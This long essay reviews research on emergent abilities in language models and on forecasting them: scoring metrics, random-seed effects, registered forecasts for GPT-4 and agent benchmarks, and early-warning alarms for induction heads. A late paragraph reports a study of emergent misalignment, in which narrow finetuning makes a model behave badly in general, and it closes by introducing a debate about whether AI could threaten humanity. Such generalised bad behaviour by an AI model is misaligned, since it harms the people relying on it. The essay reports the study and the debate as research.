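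On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

Du and colleagues also used continuous measures for the two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that the models assigned to the right option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as before. A small test does not explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because its 14,042 questions keep the random error in a score of 25% to about 0.4 points.

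A second continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. LaMDA's jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used it. Du and colleagues replied that a Brier score can improve even if a model learns nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that guesses by always being certain of option A averages 1.5, while one that guesses by giving every option 25% gets 0.75. Du and colleagues estimated that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks in Schaeffer and colleagues' chart, though they had to infer how the chart's scores were scaled.

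These results support a threshold claim for the exam questions, but they do not show a leap, because scores rose gradually once the loss had passed 2.2. Du and colleagues did not try continuous measures on the mathematical problems. Another developer cannot simply adopt 2.2 as a warning level, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models by a continuous measure based on the probability of the right option. On this measure, scores improved smoothly on a set of questions in Persian, one of Wei and colleagues' examples, but still rose sharply on MMLU and the BIG-Bench arithmetic test.

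Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty. Below the threshold, scores on easy questions rose with model size and then fell, while scores on hard questions fell and then recovered. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved even though the models were changing with size. One hard question was which way heat doesn't flow. Small models gave the correct option the lowest probability, apparently because they didn't take the word "doesn't" into account.

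### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most charts of emergent abilities show one training run at each model size. But training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how much the seed matters.

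They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. They used 250 seeds for a similar task in which models had to count further than they had in training. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. On the counting task, the chart for one seed showed a sudden jump across model sizes, while the chart for another was close to a straight line, even though the training data and all other settings were the same.

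On the addition task, the most common result jumped at a certain model size. The proportion of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs changed much more gradually. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chart can show a sudden jump even when the chance of success is rising slowly. They did find one abrupt change in that chance, when models reached three layers, or stages of processing, and runs first succeeded. The task therefore had a real minimum model size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

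They also checked whether exact match had created the two clusters. For each answer, they used the highest loss on any single token, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Unlike exact match, this measure changes continuously as the model's probabilities change. The runs still formed two clusters.

Training hundreds of full language models would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two of Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, though an appendix gives the number as 20 for the larger model.

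| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

At 10%, separate clusters also appeared in the continuous loss. But random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the runs near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the clusters differed mainly in whether a run had learned the format. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model picks up a small, distinct skill, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

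Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in models trained in the ordinary way. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and compared ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

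In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. They traced the jump to the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When they transplanted the later copy's patterns into the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained most of the missing performance. Because token probability is a continuous measure, this is good evidence of a sudden change inside the network. However, the main tests used a single question per task and the models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to the leading models.

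### What would have refuted each side

Before these tests, a supporter of the threshold claim could have said: "Below 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 models will get the digits of a sum right no more often than chance. If they do better, and improve with size, I will withdraw the claim for arithmetic." Schaeffer and colleagues' results would have counted heavily against that claim.

A supporter of the metric explanation could have said in advance, "If the probability that models assign to the right answer on any large benchmark stays at the guessing level while their pre-training loss falls, and then starts to rise, I will accept that not every threshold comes from the metric." Du and colleagues' results on MMLU and C-Eval would have met that condition.

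Each side would have had to give up part of its claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, likewise concludes that the metric explains some but not all reported jumps. It treats as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

A single run at each size would not have settled the matter. Suppose a run scores 90% if it learns some skill and 2% if it doesn't, and the chance of learning the skill rises steadily with model size.

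| Relative size | Chance that a run learns the skill | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 30% | 28% |
| 100 | 60% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 81% |

The average never rises by more than 27 points from one model size to the next. But researchers who trained one model at each size would see a single jump from 2% to 90% about 71% of the time, and that jump could occur at any of three places. About a quarter of the time, they would see the skill appear and then vanish in a larger model.

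If there were a true threshold between the second and third sizes, every run below it would fail to learn the skill and every run above it would succeed. One run per size would then always show two failures followed by two successes. But the gradually rising chances in the table produce the same pattern 34% of the time, so seeing it once is only weak evidence for a threshold. Ten runs at the second size would be far more informative. All ten would fail if there were a true threshold, but if each had a 30% chance of learning the skill, all ten would fail only about 3% of the time.

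No developer is likely to train its largest model ten times to settle this. Researchers can repeat the training of smaller models, or retrain part of a model as Zhao and colleagues did, and they can forecast a larger model's probability of success instead of a single score. A company deciding whether to release a model has a simpler task, because it only needs to know what that model can do. But if the model fails the test, the company can't assume that the next one of the same size will fail too.

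### Choosing a metric for an all-or-nothing task

If a model gets nine of the ten digits in a bank account number right, the payment still won't arrive. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about unscrambling words, for which they considered exact match the only sensible measure. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people care about. They recommend continuous measures for forecasting, and large tests for anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing score.

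A presence claim about such a task should be judged by success on the whole task. If a developer claims that a model can fill in payment forms but it gets only 2% of them right, citing its high accuracy on single digits changes the claim. A gradual claim also needs a continuous measure, because whole-task success may stay near zero while the model improves. A company that has promised to add safeguards at, say, 50% success can also use this measure as an early warning.

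The continuous measure must bear on success, though, and an average over tokens can mislead. Suppose a model gets nine tokens of every answer right 99.9% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time. Its average accuracy per token is 90%, the same as the third model in the first table, but it gets only 1% of whole answers right instead of 35%. The loss on the worst token would show the problem. For multiple-choice questions, testers should also work out in advance what a model would score by guessing, so that they do not mistake guesses spread more evenly across the options for knowledge.

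The right score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The weakest model in the first table would usually score zero on a 100-question test. But if someone could check each answer and let it try again, it would answer a given question correctly within 1,000 independent attempts about 62% of the time. Success on the first try is therefore the right score for a payment that nobody can reverse, but the wrong one for guessing a password on a system that allows unlimited attempts.

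## Predictions registered before larger models were tested

If an ability develops gradually, researchers should be able to forecast a larger model's score from the scores of smaller ones, and a large enough error would count against the claim that the development is gradual. Since 2023, several groups have published such forecasts. Some registered them before the larger model was ready, while others held out the scores of existing stronger models and checked whether the weaker models' scores would have predicted them.

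### GPT-4's score on programming problems

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. In one, researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. They fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from it, and the prediction proved accurate.

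The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged it over a group of problems, and assumed that the average follows a power law in training computation $C$:

$$-\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $k$ came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. As an invented example, suppose the left side is 3 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5%, and $k$ is 0.1. A thousandfold increase in computation then halves the left side to 1.5, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 22%.

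OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information it had before training began. It had sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models performed on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

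None of the groups included the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI could not estimate very low pass rates, so it used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This rule is sensible, but it excludes problems that small models never solve and GPT-4 solves easily. Those problems matter most to the dispute over thresholds because a supporter of a threshold claim would cite them as evidence. The report also leaves out where OpenAI registered the predictions and how large an error would have counted as a failure.

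Hindsight Neglect is a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Models must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even if luck made it turn out the other way. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well. OpenAI cited this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict, and described no advance forecast for it.

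### Predicting one score from others

OpenAI could train as many small models as it needed. Outsiders have to use published ones, and most public families come in only three to five sizes. They cannot simply pool the families by training computation either, because some developers get more ability out of the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by replacing computation with measures of ability:

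1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming among other things.
2. They used principal component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three such sums captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%.
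3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on some other task from its three sums. For most tasks they fitted it on the 47 models that had used no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and checked it on the other 30.
4. To make the curves easier to read, they converted ability into the amount of computation that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

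For unscrambling words, one of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the result was:

$$\log\frac{Y}{1-Y} = 2.00\,\log_{10} C - 6.11$$

Here $Y$ is the share of correct answers and $C$ is the Llama 2 computation in units of 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The smallest Llama 2 model has a $C$ of 84, so the formula gives it a score of about 9%. A model with ten times that $C$ should score 44%, and one with a hundred times that $C$ should score 85%.

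The curve for three-digit subtraction is much steeper, with a slope of 5.50 instead of 2.00. Over its steepest stretch, a tenfold increase takes a model from 6% to 94%. Anyone can make a forecast from this smooth curve, yet it would refute a claim that no tenfold increase adds more than 30 points. A successful forecast therefore shows that an ability is predictable, but not that it grows in small steps.

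Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used in the fit. They judged the forecasts accurate on the four emergent tasks they had highlighted: unscrambling, subtraction, multiplication and questions in Persian. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, they called the forecasts reasonable overall but "a bit off" for models that answered without writing out their reasoning. Even there, the forecasts followed the general trend and did better than forecasts based on training computation.

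They measured the errors as mean squared error but had not registered how large an error would count as failure, so they chose the descriptions "reasonable" and "a bit off" after seeing the results. In July, between the registration and the check, they also fixed a minor issue, which slightly changed their numbers. Anyone repeating the check should use the May formulas.

A more basic limit of the method as a test of the gradual claim is that it needs the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so nobody can use it alone to forecast a model that does not exist yet. Ruan and colleagues tested the claim that a model's standard benchmark scores predict how it will do on a supposedly emergent task. A new model with middling benchmark scores and a near-perfect score in Persian would have counted against that claim.

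### Bringing the jump forward

None of this helps when every available model still scores at chance, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a way to create one. They found that models finetuned on a task, meaning trained further on examples of it, start to beat chance at a lower level of general ability than models given only a few examples in a prompt. The more examples used in finetuning, the lower that level is.

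They took copies saved during the training of a model with 3 billion parameters, from an open family called OpenLLaMA, and finetuned them on different amounts of data. They then fitted a formula for the point at which improvement begins:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

$E$ is the pre-training loss at that point, $D$ is the number of finetuning examples, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Reducing $D$ to the few examples in a prompt gives a forecast for models without finetuning. Tests of larger OpenLLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, showed where the improvement actually began.

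Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is a unit of loss). All four of their main predictions did. They then removed the most heavily trained copies from the fit to test how far ahead the method could predict.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the prediction still worked, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
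| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

An error of more than 0.1 nats counted as a failure, and such errors occurred when the method was used to predict further ahead. On GSM8K, one failure fell between two successes. Snell and colleagues attributed it to noise because it only just missed the threshold, and they counted the earlier success. If they had also required every later prediction to succeed, the method would have been credited with predicting less far ahead on GSM8K. The approach would have failed if finetuning had not shifted the point at which the capability emerged, or if the shift had no regular relation to the amount of finetuning data.

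The larger models already existed when Snell and colleagues made these predictions, so the results are weaker evidence than a forecast about an untrained model would be. They did make one such forecast, for a difficult set of programming problems called APPS. The three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a larger Llama 2 would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A 600-billion-parameter Llama 2 that still solved almost none of the problems would count against the forecast, but Meta would have had to train it on the same data. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the forecast.

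The APPS forecast also shows roughly how generous the 0.1-nat margin is. The improvement was predicted to start at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters), which corresponded to a model more than four times the size. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would make the predicted size wrong by a factor of nearly three. The factor would be smaller for the OpenLLaMA models, whose loss falls faster as they grow. Even so, a fair test would compare the method with a simple guess, such as "the improvement starts at the next doubling of computation".

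### Forecasts for agents, with dates

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted when AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands and edit files by themselves, would reach certain benchmark scores. Because developers no longer publish the training computation of most leading models, the researchers based their forecasts on release dates. They used a straight line to predict the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and an S-shaped curve to convert those ratings into benchmark scores. In a test on 38 older models, they fitted the method to earlier releases and predicted later ones, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models.

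They made separate forecasts for a simple agent set-up and for the best published ones, because elicitation makes a large difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their own set-up solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified problems and the best public one solved 62.2%.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Target score | Expected date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% simple, 87% best | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
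| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% simple, 66% best | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | 1, the expert baseline | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The expected dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best set-ups, but for RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had scores only from agents whose developers had put little effort into improving them.

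The paper dates from February 2025 and contains no later scores, so it can't show whether the intervals held. Checking them requires the date on which an agent first hit each target. As of December 2026, no interval has ended, so only an early success could have refuted one. An agent would have had to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified before October 2025, 90% on Cybench before April 2026, or the expert baseline on RE-Bench before August 2025. The RE-Bench interval opened six months after publication and stays open for nearly eight years, so it was never likely to fail soon.

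The forecasts for January 2026 have a fixed date, which makes them easier to score, but they needed a margin of error and a rule about which results count. If the margin were twice the typical error on older models, any score above 68% would be consistent with the 87% forecast (which the paper gives as 85% in one place). To their credit, Pimpale and colleagues warned in advance that progress might be faster than they predicted, because their method took no account of models that use much more computation while answering. However, they didn't say how much faster, so the warning could be used to explain progress that beat the forecast by any amount.

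### Single tasks in 2026

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how long such curves stay accurate. Using thousands of open models that developers had improved after the main training run, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below for each amount of pre-training computation. They then checked these estimates against models released in the following three months.

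On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall would mean that 4% of the new models scored above the line, twice the intended share. The checks also left out any new model that used more computation than the earlier ones, so they show that the line held for a few months within the range of computation already covered, but provide little evidence about larger models.

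The line failed mainly on a benchmark of difficult mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on that benchmark rose from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest. A forecast based on size alone would have missed almost all of this gain.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no simple type of curve can fit every task, because some scores rise steadily while others level off or fall. They trained a neural network on the records of past training runs and had it predict the rest of a new run from the first fifth. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the curves used the true loss from later in the run. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results.

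The error varied widely between tasks. It was about 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and 5.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The network also needs data from the start of a training run, so developers cannot use it to forecast a model's abilities before training begins. Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks with a fixed set of answers and on models of up to 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Forecasting a new, open-ended ability in a leading model remains much harder.

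### How a failed forecast can be rescued

Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computation of the last, score 2%, 4% and 8%. An S-shaped curve through those points predicts about 15% for the fourth model, which then scores 60%. The forecaster can add a bend after the third model so that the curve passes close to all four points, which makes the result look predictable in hindsight. By Popper's rule, the bend is an ad hoc excuse unless it leads to a new prediction, such as 96% for the fifth model, and even then the original curve has failed.

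A flexible curve is acceptable if researchers fix it before the test. Hu and colleagues' network is far more flexible than any S-shaped curve, but it could still have failed on the runs they held out. Zhang and colleagues compared an S-shaped curve with a more flexible one. Both fitted the old models about equally well, and the S-shaped curve did slightly better on new models, with an average coverage error of 2.2 points against 2.4. They say they would fit a new curve if a new training method pushed many models above the current one. That is reasonable for a planning tool, provided they record that the old curve failed.

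Choosing the tasks late can also keep a forecast from failing. When a public leaderboard switched to harder benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues tried their method on three of the six. They left out two because open models did little better than chance, and one because it was too easy to predict from the scores they already had. They also set a separate computation limit for each of the three when choosing which models to fit. They explained these choices, and the forecasts were again reasonable, but the researchers had not registered any of this in May.

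Selection of this kind can make a poor method look good. If a method has an even chance of success on each of 20 independent tasks, it will succeed on at least five of them more than 99% of the time. A forecaster who picks five tasks after seeing the results can report a perfect record. OpenAI, by contrast, excluded the 15 hardest programming problems based on how the smaller models had done, so the exclusion narrowed the claim without hiding a failure.

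To prevent such rescues, forecasters need to publish a dated copy of the fitted curve, with its constants and the models used to fit it. They also need to specify in advance the tasks, the rule for dropping a task, which agent set-ups count, and which of the new model's scores, if any, the forecast may use. If they find a mistake later, they can publish a corrected forecast beside the original and score both.

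The forecasters also have to decide how many misses would refute the method. With a 90% interval for each of 20 tasks, even a sound method should miss about two. If the misses were independent, it would miss five or more only about 4% of the time. But misses can cluster, because a model that is unusually good at one task tends to be good at others, as Ruan and colleagues' first measure of ability shows. Chance differences between training runs can add to this, so one surprising model could cause ten misses. The forecasters should therefore commit to testing several new models, preferably from different developers, and set one limit on misses for the whole group.

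## Forecasting when an ability appears during training, with failure rules fixed first

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether a developer could use a signal inside a model to predict, partway through training, that an ability was about to appear in that run. Howe worked alone with one consumer graphics card, and wrote down in advance the predictions and the results that would end each line of work. The results later triggered four of those stopping rules.

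### A copying ability and the part that forms first

The ability is induction, continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Professor Okafor", a model with induction gives "Okafor" a higher probability the next time "Professor" appears. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this to two kinds of attention head, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it. An induction head, in a later layer, uses those records to find what followed the current token last time and makes the model more likely to write it again. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this because the second step needs the output of the first. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could also use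 the previous token, one-layer models began to benefit from earlier text as deeper models do.

In their models, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The components that induction heads build on can form earlier. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model on ordinary text and found that previous-token heads formed in one stage and induction heads in the next.

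Researchers call this kind of development hidden progress and have studied it most closely in grokking, where a model fits its training examples early but can handle new examples only much later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The circuit that solves new problems grew gradually while the test score stayed flat, so here too, whether the ability looks sudden depends on the measure.

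Researchers could already predict roughly when induction heads would form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

$U$ is the number of training updates before the heads form, $B$ is the number of passages in each update, and $C$ is the length of a passage in tokens. Doubling $B$ cuts the number of updates by about 23%. With updates converted into tokens, predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, and Howe wanted to predict the differences between such runs, which the random seed causes.

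### Thirty runs and one alarm

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with frequent repetition, changing only the seed. The event occurred when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive checks. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer scored 0.10.

The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before the ability in all 30 runs, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. The runs raised alarms in almost the same order as they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). However, Howe had required the slowest run to take at least 1.3 times as long as the fastest, so that there would be enough variation to predict, and it took only 1.31 times as long.

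Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step interval that should contain the event 90% of the time. It contained the event in all of the other 15 runs. Without the alarm, the interval would have needed to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs. These runs were not a blind test, so Howe fixed the rule ("the event will come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm") and then tried it on new runs with two unseen configurations.

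| Configuration | Events inside the interval | Median warning | False alarms in runs without the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 15 | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 987.5 steps | 0 of 3 |

The pass mark for the wider model was a lenient 7 of 10. A rule that is right half the time would reach it in 17% of such tests but would get all 10 right only about once in 1,000. The actual result of 10 of 10 is therefore much better evidence than a score of 7 would have been.

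### Runs that cannot gain the ability

The models gained the ability in all 30 original runs, so those runs could not test for false alarms. Even an alarm set to go off at step 5,000, regardless of what was happening inside the model, would have come 650 to 2,400 steps before the ability appeared in every run. Howe therefore built 15 blocked runs, in which induction could not form. Ten used the same language without the repetition, so there was nothing to copy, and five used models with only one layer. Howe's alarm did not go off in any of the blocked runs, while the step-5,000 alarm would have gone off in all of them.

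Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten runs without repetition, and reports that this prediction was wrong. The head's score never rose above 0.061, apparently because the head was no use in that language. Howe then designed a language in which the head had a different use, because the likely next token depended partly on the previous one. The simple alarm failed in this language, as Howe had predicted, by going off in all 10 blocked runs.

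A combined alarm, which also required early signs of copying at the same check, went off in none of the ten runs that could not gain the ability. In the ten runs that could, it ranked the event times perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe registered the combined rule before these runs, so it was not devised in response to the simple alarm's failure. Howe also discloses two earlier attempts at a misleading language. In one, nothing in the language favored a previous-token head, and in the other, induction did not develop in the time allowed.

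Ten runs without a false alarm are still weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because an alarm with a true rate of 26% would produce none in ten runs about 5% of the time. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the project's 33 blocked runs, which lowers that upper bound from 26% to about 9%, still above the 5% ceiling Howe used when choosing alarms. The calculation also assumes that the blocked runs are a fair sample of the ways a model can lack induction, and the misleading language showed how much the result depends on which ways the tester thinks of.

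Howe's claim that earlier work never scored its warning signs as forecasts is a little too strong. Two months before, *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) had reported warning times and false alarms together, although it did not hold false alarms below a set limit. Its alarm caught four of the five runs that grokked, with a median warning of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of the twelve that did not, so six of its ten alarms were false. A more sensitive setting caught all five but went off in eleven of the other twelve.

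### Four stopping rules and three repairs

Before turning to language models, Howe tested alarms on 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on handwritten digits. Three of the four stopping rules that were triggered come from that work.

| What the stopping rule concerned | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keeping false alarms to 5% | No alarm managed it on the arithmetic runs. Blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their event. |
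| Reusing an alarm's settings on another task | Thresholds fitted to arithmetic failed on digits, and the reverse. |
| Confirming a promising internal signal | The signal had given 34,200 steps of warning. In fresh runs it gave false alarms, and it turned out to detect mainly Howe's changes to the training method. |
| Finding one training setting that controls the gap between alarm and event | Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap. |

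Each of these ended a method or a hypothesis, and the project continued. The last one also showed that the fixed interval of 825 to 1,125 steps could not hold in general. The interval had passed its two blind tests because neither change had much effect on the pace of training.

Howe then looked back over 80 runs and found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event. The new rule put the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm's step number. Howe set that rule before running five models at a new learning rate, and all five events fell inside the interval. Popper's rule allows this repair, but the new forecast is much vaguer than the old one. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the old rule gives steps 6,325 to 6,625 and the new one gives 6,105 to 7,480. The new interval is nearly as wide as the whole spread of the original 30 runs, so the new rule is useful mainly when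 the training settings change. Five runs are also few, since a rule that is right 55% of the time would get all five about one time in twenty.

Howe also changed the definition of the event for the Pythia models. It was first defined as reaching half of a run's own maximum, but a single outlier late in training made this definition fail. If a model's copying advantage levels off at 10 nats, for example, the event is set at 5, but one outlying reading of 25 moves it to 12.5, a level the model reaches only in that reading. The same flaw had already spoiled part of the grokking work. Howe switched to a fixed level after seeing the Pythia data, which weakens the Pythia result. This does not affect the 30 runs, because their registered plan used a fixed level from the start.

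Howe's registered prediction that the previous-token alarm would beat one based on training loss also failed. The plan was to compare them by rank correlation alone, and both scored 0.977. The loss alarm's threshold had been chosen in hindsight to give it the best chance. Its rank correlation was high because it went off at about the time the ability appeared, but its median warning was only 50 steps, and at worst it came 25 steps after the event. Howe reports the tie as a failed prediction and now scores correlation and warning time together. The change is sensible, and the gap in warning time, 975 steps against 50, is too large to be an artefact of the new scoring, but the result of the registered comparison is still a tie.

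Howe's dated plans are in a public code repository that Howe controls, and no outside registry or judge took part.

### Warning signs in larger models

The forecasts cover one named ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, and earlier research had already identified the warning sign. Howe also checked the order of events in public models from three families, under a rule that the claim would fail if copying ever appeared before the previous-token head, which never happened. In OLMo-2, the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the head but no copying ability. However, Howe could not use public models to test the timing of individual runs, because all five Pythia models examined gained the ability at the same checkpoint.

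The order in which types of attention head appear can also depend on how many heads the definition requires. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models with about a billion active parameters. In one of them, three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but it took until 117 billion for thirty previous-token heads to form. This does not contradict Howe, who looked for a single strong head, but an alarm that required thirty would have gone off far too late. Xu also found that the induction heads present at the start and at the end of training overlapped by only about a third, so an alarm should check all the heads instead of just one.

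Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found similar turnover among neurons, which refuted a prediction fixed in advance. Wilam had predicted that the neurons responding most to each element of the Python language would settle during the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they did not settle for any of 169 elements. To check that the test could detect settling, Wilam added artificial cases of settling to the data. The test detected 99% of the abrupt cases but none of the gradual cases dated to 1 trillion tokens or later. The result is therefore strong evidence against abrupt settling but little evidence about gradual settling late in training.

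Researchers know of a few other precursors. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). Some of its attention heads began to link grammatically related words shortly before its grammar scores improved. When the researchers suppressed those links during training, the scores did not improve in the same way. Yet among models trained with different random seeds, those with more of this attention structure were no better at grammar, so a precursor can be necessary for an ability without showing how strong that ability will be.

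*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism and then look for traces of it in earlier copies. It also warns that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking carry over to large-scale training. Another approach is to use easier skills as the warning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters picked up skills in a fairly consistent order, and proposes using that order to check whether a training run is ahead of schedule.

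Results so far are less encouraging for behaviour that matters more to safety. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an alarm for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. The alarm was a good detector, with a false-positive rate of only 2%, but it did not work as a forecast. Among 24 runs with both an alarm and an event, the alarm came before the event in four, at the same step in sixteen and after it in four, so the median warning time was zero.

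A developer that trains its largest model only once has no comparison runs in which the ability was blocked. Howe suggests creating some by removing the training data that an ability needs. This is possible in models much larger than two-layer ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers filtered out text related to biological hazards, and which did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The developers built these models to test a safeguard, but they could also be used to test an alarm for that knowledge, which should not go off.

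## The Mathematical Olympiad bet between two views of AI progress

Howe's forecasts concerned one ability in small models. Arguments about where AI as a whole is heading are much broader, and it is hard to find a result that the two sides predict differently. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to find one in November 2021. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with AI visibly transforming the economy before it became powerful enough to threaten humanity. Yudkowsky thought there was more room for sudden jumps.

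Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ends the world. But Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on growth before 2045 unless the world ended first. Another suggestion was that someone would spend $10 trillion training a single model, but Christiano didn't expect that to happen in time either. They settled on a question about mathematics because they disagreed about it and could check the answer within four years.

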